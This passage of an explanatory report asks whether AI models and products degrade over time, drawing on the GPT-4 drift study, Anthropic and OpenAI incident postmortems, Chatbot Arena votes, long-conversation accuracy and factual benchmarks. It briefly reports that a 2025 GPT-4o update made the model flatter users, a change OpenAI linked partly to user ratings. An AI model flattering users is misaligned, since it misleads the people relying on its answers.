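| Composites identified correctly | 352 of 500 | 499 of 500 |
| Overall accuracy | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The row for primes still shows the original 97.6% and 2.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor used only composites with no factor below 30, so the results for the 352 composites don't necessarily contradict theirs. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from all those between 1,000 and 20,000, about 67% of which are even or end in 5. On a set that is half primes, labelling the numbers that are even or end in 5 "composite" and everything else "prime" would score 83.7%, almost exactly the March version's score. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 followed such a rule, but it makes the 84% weak evidence that the model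 could test a number without an obvious factor. In one March answer, it wrote that 4,323 is not divisible by 3, although 3 × 1,441 = 4,323.

Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to solve 50 easy exercises from the programming site LeetCode, and submitted each answer exactly as the model had written it. The share of answers that ran and passed fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version. But the June version had put formatting marks around its code, of the kind that chat windows use to display programs, even though the prompt asked for code only. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that nobody had checked whether the code itself was right. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text for the revised paper, the March version passed 52% and the June version passed 70%. The code had probably improved, but the added formatting would have broken any customer's software that ran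 the answers directly.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do with the right prompt, from its behaviour, which is what it does with a given prompt. They argue that capabilities come from pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat for an update. Behaviour, they say, regularly changes when developers fine-tune the model later. On this reading, the paper showed a change in behaviour but not a loss of capability.

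One result in the revised paper is harder to dismiss than those for prime numbers and code. The researchers asked 500 questions about how many "happy numbers" a short interval contains. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1 (13 becomes 1 + 9 = 10, which becomes 1). GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in the March version to 35.2% in the June version, when always answering "one" would have scored about 33%. Without a request for step-by-step work, the March version scored only 27% and the June version 32%. So nearly all of the loss came from the June version no longer working in steps when asked. Its average answer was 10 characters long, down from about 2,160 in March.

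GPT-4 may well have kept the capability, but this was a real regression because a customer who kept using the same prompt got far more wrong answers. The decline wasn't general, since GPT-4 got about 15 fewer questions right on a 340-question medical exam but solved slightly more visual puzzles, and the older GPT-3.5 improved on the prime-number test from 49.6% to 76.2%. OpenAI had acknowledged in July 2023 that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse", according to a copy of the Scientific American article at the Genetic Literacy Project. Two snapshots can't show a gradual decline, and the researchers couldn't see from outside what OpenAI had changed.

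### Three bugs in Claude in 2025

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse, and the company opened an investigation in late August. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline to three separate bugs in the systems that serve the models to users.

The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's systems started sending 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for long inputs of up to a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic over its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones, reaching 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.

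About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Even a small error rate can affect that many people. At a constant rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. But the misrouted messages came in clusters, because the system tended to keep sending a user's follow-up messages to the same server. So some people had a long run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong, and their reports contradicted each other.

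The second bug began on 25 August, when Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on servers using TPUs, Google's AI chips. The bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. It affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third bug was in the step that picks the next token. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. Under some conditions this method returned completely wrong results, and it could even drop the most probable token. If the right token has a probability of 95% and the software drops it, the next token has to come from the remaining 5%, so the answer may be wrong even though the model's weights haven't changed. A temporary fix from December 2024 had hidden the fault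 until 26 August, when engineers removed the fix because they believed they had solved the underlying problem. Anthropic confirmed the bug in the small model Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models.

Anthropic had caught none of this in its tests before release. The company says that its evaluations were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The first bug would have been hard to detect with any test of average accuracy. Even if all of the 0.8% of requests that were misrouted had failed, the score would have fallen by at most 0.8 percentage points, and it takes thousands of questions to detect a drop that small. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

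Anthropic rolled back the faulty configuration on 2 September. It released a routing fix on 4 September, and the fix reached Anthropic's own services and Google's cloud by 16 September. The company also switched to an exact method for picking tokens, added tests for unexpected characters, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems customers use.

Anthropic disclosed the faults in stages. The software blogger Willison (2025) recorded in *Anthropic status* that the company first reported a fault that had affected two Opus models for 56.5 hours. On 9 September it added that a small percentage of Sonnet 4 requests had been affected for almost a month.

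### No single cause in Codex

OpenAI investigated its programming tool Codex after complaints increased around the launch of the model gpt-5-codex on 15 September 2025, although the company's own usage and main product statistics showed no decline. Thibault Sottiaux ("Tibo"), who leads Codex, assigned a group of engineers to work only on the investigation for a week. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), dated 31 October, reported that they had found several small problems, but no large one that would explain a consistent decline.

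Tests on each type of hardware showed slightly worse results on some older machines, which OpenAI then removed. A bug in token selection made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. In rare cases, when Codex failed to edit a file, it deleted and rewrote the file, which could cause problems if something interrupted it between the two steps. Codex also sometimes retried slow tasks with longer and longer waiting times.

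Compaction probably affected more people. When a conversation almost fills the space available to the model, Codex has the model summarise it and continue from the summary. Tests confirmed that results got worse with each compaction in a session, and a growing share of sessions used compaction. Suppose Codex succeeds on 80% of tasks in ordinary sessions and 60% in compacted ones. If the share of compacted sessions rises from 10% to 30%, the overall success rate falls from 78% to 74% without any change to the software.

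A summary of a summary loses detail, much as a model trained on another model's output does, but the loss affects only that conversation and doesn't change the model's weights. OpenAI changed Codex to avoid summarising earlier summaries and added a warning that long conversations can make the model less accurate.

The engineers also tested successive releases of the Codex command-line program and two months of changes to the prompt, and neither explained a decline. They ruled out web search and two stray line breaks that a software change had added to every request. To see what customers saw, OpenAI moved all its staff onto the same setup as outside users. It also removed more than 60 switches that turned experimental features on and off, since each could make two users' versions of the product differ.

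### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In spring 2026, complaints about Claude Code led to another investigation. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the product, none of which affected the model's weights or the API.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes took so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results at medium effort, but Anthropic judged the extra speed to be worth it. Users disagreed, though most kept the default even though they could change it. Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April and now calls it the wrong trade-off.

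The next change was meant to save money and time when someone returned to an old session. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for each edit remain available to the model. From 26 March, the program was supposed to delete old reasoning once if a session had been idle for over an hour, but a bug made it do so on every later turn too. As the session continued, the model had less and less of its earlier reasoning to work from, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

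This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated changes made it hard to reproduce inside the company. One of those changes suppressed the bug in most sessions. Anthropic took over a week to find it. Afterwards, the company had two of its models review the faulty code, along with the related code they needed. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 didn't.

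On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls (steps such as running a command or editing a file) and normally no more than 100 in its final answer. Several weeks of testing had found no regression. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with the new line in place, and they removed it on 20 April. A drop on one evaluation out of many could be due to chance, and Anthropic doesn't say how many questions the evaluation had, but chance is less likely because the drop appeared in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

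The company hasn't published the share of users affected by any of these changes. Each started suddenly and had a known end, but the first two overlapped, the third followed within a week, and they affected different people. Together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline over almost seven weeks. A user affected by one after another could reasonably have called this gradual drift.

Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code and to run a broad set of tests for each model on every change to the system prompt. A reader in a Hacker News discussion of *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* asked why the continuous quality tests promised in September 2025 hadn't caught these faults. Those tests probably measured something else. Tests that send questions straight to the API bypass Claude Code, and tests that always open a new session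 can't trigger a bug that appears only after a session has been idle for an hour.

### Later faults

Companies have explained some later incidents much less fully. On 15 May 2026, Sottiaux wrote that his team was looking into reports that GPT-5.5 was performing worse in Codex, but that "systems are healthy". Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, replied that people sometimes make such reports only because they have got used to the model and want more. The next day Sottiaux said the team had found and fixed two issues that could explain a decline over roughly the previous 48 hours. According to Editor J's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, OpenAI never published what the two issues were.

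OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), the first notice of an incident on 27 October, lists three affected parts of the API but gives no cause. "Degraded performance" on a status page can also mean slow or failed requests, so the notice isn't evidence that answers became less accurate.

### The causes compared

The table lists the main faults from the three detailed investigations.

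| Fault | Part of the product | When | Known reach or effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: requests sent to the wrong servers | Routing | 5 August to mid-September 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Claude: nonsensical tokens | Server configuration | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Share not published |
| Claude: most probable token dropped | Token selection | 26 August to 12 September 2025 | Share not published |
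| Codex: older machines | Hardware | Not published | Slightly worse results |
| Codex: repeated compaction | Context handling | Increasing during 2025 | Worse with each compaction |
| Codex: switching languages | Token selection | Not published | Under 0.25% of sessions |
| Claude Code: less reasoning | Default setting | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Most users kept the lower setting |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | Context handling | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Sessions resumed after an hour |
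| Claude Code: word limits | System prompt | 16 to 20 April 2026 | 3% drop on one evaluation |

All the faults in the table were in the serving layer, and the fixes were corrections to software, settings or hardware. None of the three investigations traced a decline to training on model output or to any change in a model's weights. If the weights had deteriorated, restoring an old setting would not have brought the quality back.

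Training has caused at least two other problems in products. OpenAI linked the first, the GPT-4o update of April 2025, partly to user ratings. The second, GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, especially in Codex, affected style and not correctness. *OpenAI Tracks Down GPT-5.5 Goblins* (2026) reports that the company had trained a "Nerdy" personality with a reward signal that accidentally favoured metaphors about such creatures. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered out training samples full of creatures.

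The investigations provide much less evidence about slow changes. In each case the engineers were looking for a problem that had arisen within weeks or months, and they compared the product with its recent past. This method would have missed a loss of half a point from one model version to the next, because the loss would have been present both before and after the complaints began.

The companies also investigated themselves, and a software bug is a less embarrassing explanation for a developer than a worse model or a deliberate saving. Anthropic states that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load, but outsiders can't confirm this. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a commenter who suspected that Anthropic deleted old reasoning to cut its costs and used speed as an excuse. Anthropic's own account mentions both speed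 and cost, though the cost it describes is the user's. Still, companies have sometimes published explanations that embarrass them. Anthropic admitted that it had knowingly accepted slightly worse answers in exchange for speed, and OpenAI traced both the flattery and the goblins to its own training.

### What outsiders could check

Claude Code saves a record of each session on the user's computer, and Stella Laurenzo published an analysis of 6,852 of these records, containing 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ reports that Laurenzo found the model had shifted from reading code before changing it towards editing straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. One would expect these changes from a lower effort setting and deleted reasoning, so the records support Anthropic's explanation, though not every claim in the analysis has such support. The records describe how the model worked and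 don't directly measure how often its results were correct.

InfoQ also reports that a Reddit user found instructions to be brief in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. But the user quoted the words "short and concise", which aren't in the line that Anthropic published, so this may be a different instruction that the company never promised to remove.

Outsiders could not directly see the faults in routing, hardware or token selection, so they couldn't verify that 16% of requests went to the wrong servers or that the figure later fell to zero. Anthropic did give the engineers responsible for the TPU software a short program that reproduced the token-selection bug, so at least one group outside the Claude team could examine the bug.

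Outsiders can look for the effects of such faults without knowing the cause. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes an independent tracker that runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day from the test SWE-Bench Pro. It uses the ordinary command-line program, so it can detect changes to the product as well as to the model. With one day's 50 tasks, a change in the pass rate must be about 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant. The threshold falls to 4.8 points over a week (350 tasks) and 2.3 points over four weeks (1,400 tasks).

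These thresholds are too high to detect most of the faults in the table. The word limits were in place for about four days, or 200 to 250 tasks, so the pass rate would have had to change by roughly six points to be detected. Anthropic measured a drop of 3%. In its first weeks, the routing bug could have lowered a score by at most 0.8 points, which is below even the four-week threshold. The lower reasoning effort lasted 34 days, long enough to detect a change of about two points, but Anthropic calls the loss slight and gives no figure. Even a drop exactly as large as a threshold would be detected only about half the time.

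By OpenAI's estimate, about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, and these make small declines even harder to detect. If results on the broken tasks don't depend on the quality of the model's code, a ten-point fall on the sound tasks shows up in the tracker as a seven-point fall.

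## Why can an unchanged model seem to get worse?

OpenAI found two faults after users complained about GPT-5.5 in Codex. Altman's suggestion that people get used to a model and start to want more could still explain other complaints. To test that suggestion, many people would need to judge the same unchanged models over a long period without knowing which model they are judging.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* uses such records from the website Chatbot Arena. A visitor writes a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models, and votes that one is better, that they are tied, or that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

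The researchers kept the 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were fixed versions, either dated snapshots or models with published weights. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Most pairs were on the site for only a few months, so this trend comes from many overlapping pairs. But fourteen pairs had at least fifty votes in mid-2023 and at least fifty in 2024, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

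Of the 18 models with enough votes to check, 17 showed a significant rise, so anyone tracking them one at a time would have concluded that nearly all of them were deteriorating. When the researchers subtracted the monthly changes they had measured on other models' pairs, the average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, so most of the change was common to all the models.

Meanwhile, the site kept adding better models. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes at the start and 20.6% at the end, including votes on new models. People rejected both answers about as often as before, although the answers had become much better.

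### The voter's threshold

Chen and colleagues describe a vote with a simple model. The voter sees some quality in each answer, *q*ₐ and *q*ᵦ, and has a threshold *r* that an answer must reach to be acceptable. The vote is "both are bad" if

max(*q*ₐ, *q*ᵦ) < *r*.

Suppose a voter would give answer A six points out of ten and answer B four. With a threshold of five, the voter picks A. With a threshold of seven, the voter rejects both but still thinks A is better.

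If the quality of the better answer follows a bell curve, the threshold only has to rise by about 0.29 standard deviations to increase the rejected share from 15.5% to 23.3%.

A voter may also read more closely, notice more flaws, and judge the same answer to be worse. The researchers call a voter "pickier" in either case, because they can't tell from the votes which of the two happened. The remaining possibility is that the answers really got worse, for instance because people asked harder questions or something in the serving layer changed.

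If voters had only become pickier, they should still prefer the same models, and in 2024 they did. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month, while the stronger model still won about two-thirds of the votes that picked a winner. The stronger model's share had fallen during 2023, but the early figures come from few votes and a small set of models. All the models could also have got worse by a similar amount without changing the ranking, so the researchers checked other causes separately.

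### Harder prompts, different servers or different voters?

| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All votes on fixed pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for the prompt's language, content, difficulty and length | 1.57 |
| Easy English prompts with a single question and answer | 1.30 |
| Only models with a stable answer length | 1.16 |
| Only changes between updates to the website | 1.03 |
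| The same voter over time | 1.90 |
| The same voter judging the same pair again | 2.30 |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

People may ask harder questions as they learn what AI can do. LMSYS, the research organisation that ran the site, used a language model to label every prompt for features such as complexity and domain knowledge. Adjusting for these labels, language and length hardly changed the result.

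A snapshot's weights stay the same, but a company can still change its system prompt or limit the length of its answers. Either change would usually affect how much the model writes. Among models whose answers stayed about the same length, the rise was smaller but still clear. Such changes could therefore explain part of the overall rise, though the models with stable answer lengths also differ from the rest in other ways.

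The website's voting page changed 56 times during the study. The share of "both are bad" votes kept rising between the major changes, and it didn't jump more at those changes than at other dates.

Individual voters became harsher over time, which wouldn't have happened if the only change were enthusiasts leaving and sceptics arriving. Later arrivals were also harsher from their first recorded vote, as one would expect if they were already used to better AI elsewhere. Seeing a strong model in one comparison didn't make a voter harsher in the next, so voters' standards seem to rise over months of experience.

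The study has important gaps. It identifies voters by network address, but several people in an office may share an address, and one person may change addresses. The log doesn't include the prompts, so the researchers couldn't compare votes on the same question in 2023 and 2024. For prompts that LMSYS had flagged as frequently repeated, the estimated rise was 1.61 points a month, but there were too few votes to distinguish this from zero.

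The study also can't show that better models raised people's standards. The average quality of the models on the site rose almost steadily over time, so anything else that did the same over those months would fit the votes equally well. The data end in August 2024, and standards may have risen at a different rate since then.

Still, this is good evidence that ratings of an unchanged model can fall month after month. A "both are bad" vote from 2024 doesn't mean quite the same thing as one from 2023, and that difference also matters to developers who train models on such ratings.

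### Decline within a long conversation

An unchanged model can also give worse answers as a conversation gets longer. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested this with 100-turn conversations in which the model had to keep track of something, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses. One message might report that warehouse B had received 40 crates of a part, and the next might ask how many it now held. A program calculated the right answer at every turn.

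In one version, the model received the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier answers. In the other, it received only the newest message and a correct, up-to-date summary of the stock or budget.

| Model | Whole conversation, turns 1–5 | Turns 6–20 | Turns 21–100 | Correct summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 25% | 9% | 65% |
| Llama 3 70B | 60% | 31% | 11% | 69% |
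| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 31% | 8% | 71% |

Harder questions can't explain the fall. In conversations where the questions stayed easy, accuracy after turn 20 was 10–14% with the whole conversation and 82–86% with the summary.

One likely cause is that mistakes persist. If a model updates a running total correctly 90% of the time and never recovers from an error, the total has a 59% chance of being right after five turns and a 12% chance after twenty. But the summary simultaneously removed the model's old mistakes, most of the text and the need to work through past updates, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

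In a separate experiment, Şenol took 48 school mathematics problems that other researchers had split into several messages, and gave models the same user messages with and without the model's own earlier replies. GPT-4o-mini solved 33 problems with its replies included and 43 without them. The small model Mistral-7B solved 3 with its replies and 17 without. Llama 4 Scout solved 41 and 46, a difference that could be chance. So keeping the replies lowers accuracy, though their length may matter as well as their content.

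Users get little warning of this. In the long conversations, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last twenty, but its score for logical coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. When Şenol sampled several replies to the same message, the replies also became more alike. A model that has adopted a wrong total can still reason sensibly from it, so the answer will look as good as a right one.

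These figures probably overstate the problem for current products, because the models were older and fairly weak and the tasks required exact bookkeeping. Şenol tried to include a stronger model, Gemma 4 31B, but even the hard questions were too easy for it. But OpenAI found an effect in the same direction in Codex, where results got worse each time the program compacted a conversation.

Users can mistake a drop in accuracy over a long conversation for a decline over months if their habits change. Someone who asked a chatbot single questions in March might be running a whole project in one conversation by June. Based on GPT-4o-mini's figures, average accuracy would be 61% over a five-turn conversation, 34% over twenty turns and 14% over a hundred. The user would see worse answers in June than in March, even though the model hadn't changed. Some people also keep one conversation open for weeks,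 so it gets longer as time passes.

Starting a new conversation removes the effect, but would not undo a change in the model's weights. Carrying over a short summary of the important facts helps, though the summary is worth checking first. Şenol's summaries came from a program that made no mistakes, so a summary written by the model would probably work less well.

### Answers that go out of date

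A model's training cut-off is the date its training data end. Its knowledge of events in the months before that date can be less reliable, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5, probably because people keep writing about an event for months or years afterwards. If the data end in July, they may include only a few pages about what happened in June and many older pages describing the situation before then.

Chatbot Arena itself provides an example. Between November 2023 and August 2024, five new models each outranked every earlier model in Chen and colleagues' ratings. A model with a cut-off in October 2023 might have correctly named the best model on the site at that time, but the same answer would have been wrong from November.

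How much this matters depends on what people ask. Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right at its cut-off, and a share *s* of the questions concern facts that last two years on average before they change. If the chance of a change is constant, the loss after *t* years is

80% × *s* × (1 − e^(−*t*/2)).

| Time since the cut-off | 2% of questions concern such facts | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
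| 6 months | 0.4 points | 1.8 points | 8.8 points |
| 1 year | 0.6 points | 3.1 points | 15.7 points |
| 2 years | 1.0 points | 5.1 points | 25.3 points |

Someone who asks for help with essays might be in the first column, and someone who asks about current software versions might be in the last. So they could use the same model for two years and disagree about whether it had got worse.

This loss of accuracy is slow, but it doesn't build up across versions, because a new model usually has a later cut-off. Accuracy on current facts would fall between releases and jump back with each new one. A chatbot with web search can avoid much of the loss by looking up the current answer, if it searches and finds a reliable page.

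A test can separate outdated answers from other errors by using two answer keys, one with the facts at the model's cut-off and one with current facts. Suppose a model got 800 of 1,000 questions right at its cut-off, and 100 of the answers have since changed, including 80 that it had got right. It will still score 80% on the old key but only about 72% on the new one. If a bug or a bad update had damaged the model, its score would fall on both. Le's experiment with invented people similarly counted outdated cities separately from other wrong answers.

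Outdated knowledge could also explain some of the harsher votes on Chatbot Arena. It would affect all fixed models, and both returning voters and newcomers would notice it. None of the difficulty labels records whether a prompt was about recent events, so adjusting for them doesn't remove the effect. But outdated knowledge is unlikely to explain most of the rise in "both are bad" votes. Their share for the same pair of models was 17.8 points higher in August 2024 than in May 2023. To account for all of that, outdated facts would have had to spoil both answers in more than a sixth of comparisons, on top of any they already spoiled in May 2023.

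### Do developers trust AI less than before?

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asks developers every year how much they trust AI. In its *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), 43% said they trusted the accuracy of AI output and 30% distrusted it. Trust had been one point lower in 2023, according to Digitalisation World's *Gap between AI use and trust in its output continues to widen*. In 2025, 33% trusted it and 46% distrusted it, according to Waters (2026) in *Stack Overflow Survey*. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) gives different figures for trust but a similar drop, from 40% to 29%.

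Much of that drop may come from a change in who answered the question. In 2024, 37,302 people answered it, almost exactly the number who said they were using AI. In 2025, people who didn't use AI seem to have answered it too. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 49% of daily users and 30% of weekly users trusted AI in 2025. According to Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026), 47.1% of respondents used AI daily, 17.7% weekly and 13.7% less often.

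If these figures describe the same group of people, at least 36% of AI users trusted AI in 2025, even if none of the occasional users did. The overall figure of 33% is lower, so it must include non-users. If no non-users trusted AI, 42% of users did. Trust among users therefore probably fell by one to seven points, rather than ten.

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) used new answer options for its question about trust in AI output, which may explain some of the apparent recovery in trust. More than 87% of respondents reported some level of trust, up from 31% the year before.

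| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or does not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% includes everyone who chose one of the four answers beginning "I trust it". A developer who distrusted AI in 2025 and checked everything it wrote could choose the most popular of these in 2026 without changing their mind, so the figures for the two years can't be compared.

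The people taking the survey have also changed. Our World in Data points out that respondents choose to take part and aren't a random sample of developers. Their number fell from about 65,000 in 2024 to just under 31,000 in 2026. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% said they were visiting the site less for simple questions. Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own channels, so developers who are happy with AI's answers may be less likely to see the survey.

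Even a perfectly consistent survey would measure how accurate people think AI is, not how accurate it is. In 2025, 45% of respondents said they were frustrated by AI solutions that are "almost right, but not quite", the most common complaint. People notice such errors only if they look closely, so the complaint could become more common because people check more carefully, even if the errors don't increase.

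### How much weight do complaints deserve?

Complaints have been right often enough to take seriously. In both Claude investigations and the Codex one, they led engineers to real faults that the companies' tests had missed. But some people will also complain about an unchanged model, so the number of complaints is weak evidence by itself.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a product has a real fault in one month out of ten. Complaints surge in 80% of the months with a fault, but also in 30% of the others. A surge then raises the chance of a fault from 10% to only 23%. Now suppose that users report something more specific, such as Thai words in English answers, and that such reports appear in half of the months with a fault but in only 1% of the others. These reports raise the chance from 10% to 85%. The details of complaints can therefore be better evidence of a fault than their volume,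 because users with rising standards may find an unchanged model's answers dull, but they have no reason to start reporting Thai words.

Timing also provides some evidence. A standard that rises over months shouldn't produce a sudden wave of complaints, whereas most of the confirmed faults began on a particular day. But a sudden rise in dissatisfaction doesn't always mean that a model has changed. On Chatbot Arena, the share of "both are bad" votes for unchanged pairs jumped by 8.7 points around 7 August 2024, when the number of votes per day rose from about 5,800 to 7,500. The log doesn't show the cause, but an influx of different voters or prompts could have produced the jump.

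A user who suspects a decline can check some of the explanations directly. Each check needs many questions or repeated attempts, because answers vary by chance.

| Check | What the result can show |
|---|---|
| Ask the same question in a new conversation | If the answers improve, the old conversation was probably the problem |
| Ask about facts that haven't changed for years | If these answers are as good as before, the model's knowledge may be out of date |
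| Send the same prompts to the older snapshot, if it is still available | If the old snapshot does better, the newer model may be worse at this task |
| Compare saved answers with new ones without seeing the dates | If the old ones don't win more often, the user's standard may have risen |

The last check is to compare old and new answers side by side, the kind of judgment that stayed stable on Chatbot Arena in 2024. If the old and new answers are equally good, the new ones will win fewer than 40 of 100 comparisons only about 2% of the time. The old answers have to be a fair sample, however. People tend to save answers that impressed them, and a new answer to the same question would often lose to one of those even if the model hadn't changed.

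## Are newer models less accurate than the ones they replaced?

Successive models' scores on the same factual test can show whether models in general have become less accurate, which a few saved answers can't. If machine-written text on the web were making each new model worse, scores should have fallen since 2023, and the fall should be clearest in 2026, when Visokay and colleagues found AI text on about a quarter of crawlable pages.

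The best tests for this are closed-book, which means that the model has no web search and must answer from its weights.

### The same questions for successive models

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a closed-book test called AA-Omniscience. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics and come from academic and industry sources (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and a model neither gains nor loses points for declining to answer.

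When the test came out in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In spring 2026, the top net score was 33, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Artificial Analysis. After Claude Fable 5.1 was released in September, the top score was 44, for GPT-6 Astra. In October, the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67 on the harder set, which the company describes in its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

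Developers publish other closed-book results, often in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Google DeepMind (2025) compared two Gemini models on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to one of Anthropic's system cards, gives results for 100Q-Hard, the company's internal set of difficult questions. OpenAI's figures come from its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) and *Why language models hallucinate*.

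| Test and measure | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified, score | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 54.5% | Gemini 3 Pro: 72.1% |
| AA-Omniscience, net score | GPT-5.5: 20 | GPT-6 Astra: 43 |
| AA-Omniscience, right answers | Claude Fable 5: 65% | Claude Fable 5.1: 67% |
| 100Q-Hard, right answers | Claude Opus 4.6: 41% | Claude Mythos Preview: 60.1% |
| SimpleQA, right answers | OpenAI o1: 47% | OpenAI o3: 49% |
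| SimpleQA, right answers (small models) | OpenAI o4-mini: 24% | gpt-5-thinking-mini: 22% |

The newer model is more accurate in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, the newer model declined to answer about half the questions, and the share of wrong answers fell from 75% to 26%.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the test itself, explains in *SimpleQA Verified* that Google's official score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted answers that are right. If *c* is the share answered correctly and *a* the share attempted, the score is 2*c* / (1 + *a*), so a model can raise it by guessing less. If both of Google's published figures are scores of this kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro got at most 54.5% of the questions right, and Gemini 3 Pro got at least 56.4%, even if every answer it attempted was correct. The share of right answers therefore rose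 whether the figures are these combined scores or simply the share of questions answered correctly.

It's also hard to say that any of these models avoided the polluted web. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 gives a knowledge cut-off of June 2026 and lists public web data and other models' output among the training material. Fable 5.1 had a net score of 43 on AA-Omniscience, compared with 26 for Claude Opus 4.7 in the spring.

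Some of the later models are probably larger, and larger models tend to store more facts. A gain in accuracy from size could therefore hide a loss from the training data. This makes it harder to isolate the effect of the training data, but it doesn't matter if the question is only whether the products have become less accurate.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

A model that answers more questions can give both more right answers and more wrong ones. On AA-Omniscience, the share of wrong answers equals the share of right answers minus the net score. The results below may be off by a point or so because of rounding.

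| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (harder set) | 79% | 12% | 9% |

These figures are easy to confuse with the "hallucination rate" that Artificial Analysis also publishes. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement, and the company calculates the rate by dividing wrong answers by all answers that weren't fully right. For Fable 5.2 that is about 12 / 21, or 57%, although only 12% of all its answers were wrong. A tiny model can do much better on this measure by declining nearly every question, and one with about a billion weights had a rate of 1%, the lowest on the board at the time. *Behold Mythos!* reported that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for right answers but 15th for avoiding wrong ones when it came out. A model can therefore have a high hallucination rate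 even if it answers more questions correctly than any earlier model.

In Anthropic's own tests, it isn't clear whether Claude Mythos 5.1 is more accurate than the older Mythos 5. It declined fewer AA-Omniscience questions, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score of 57 was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. The older model might be safer for someone who trusts every answer, because it gave fewer wrong ones, but someone who checks every answer might prefer the newer model.

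Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 also have identical weights, yet Anthropic measured 57 for Mythos and Artificial Analysis measured 43 for Fable. Anthropic used only the public questions. Fable has extra safeguards that can pass a request to a weaker model, and the two testers may have used different settings or marking. Comparing one tester's figure for an old model with another's for a new one could easily show a 14-point decline even if accuracy had not fallen.

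### OpenAI's reasoning models of 2025

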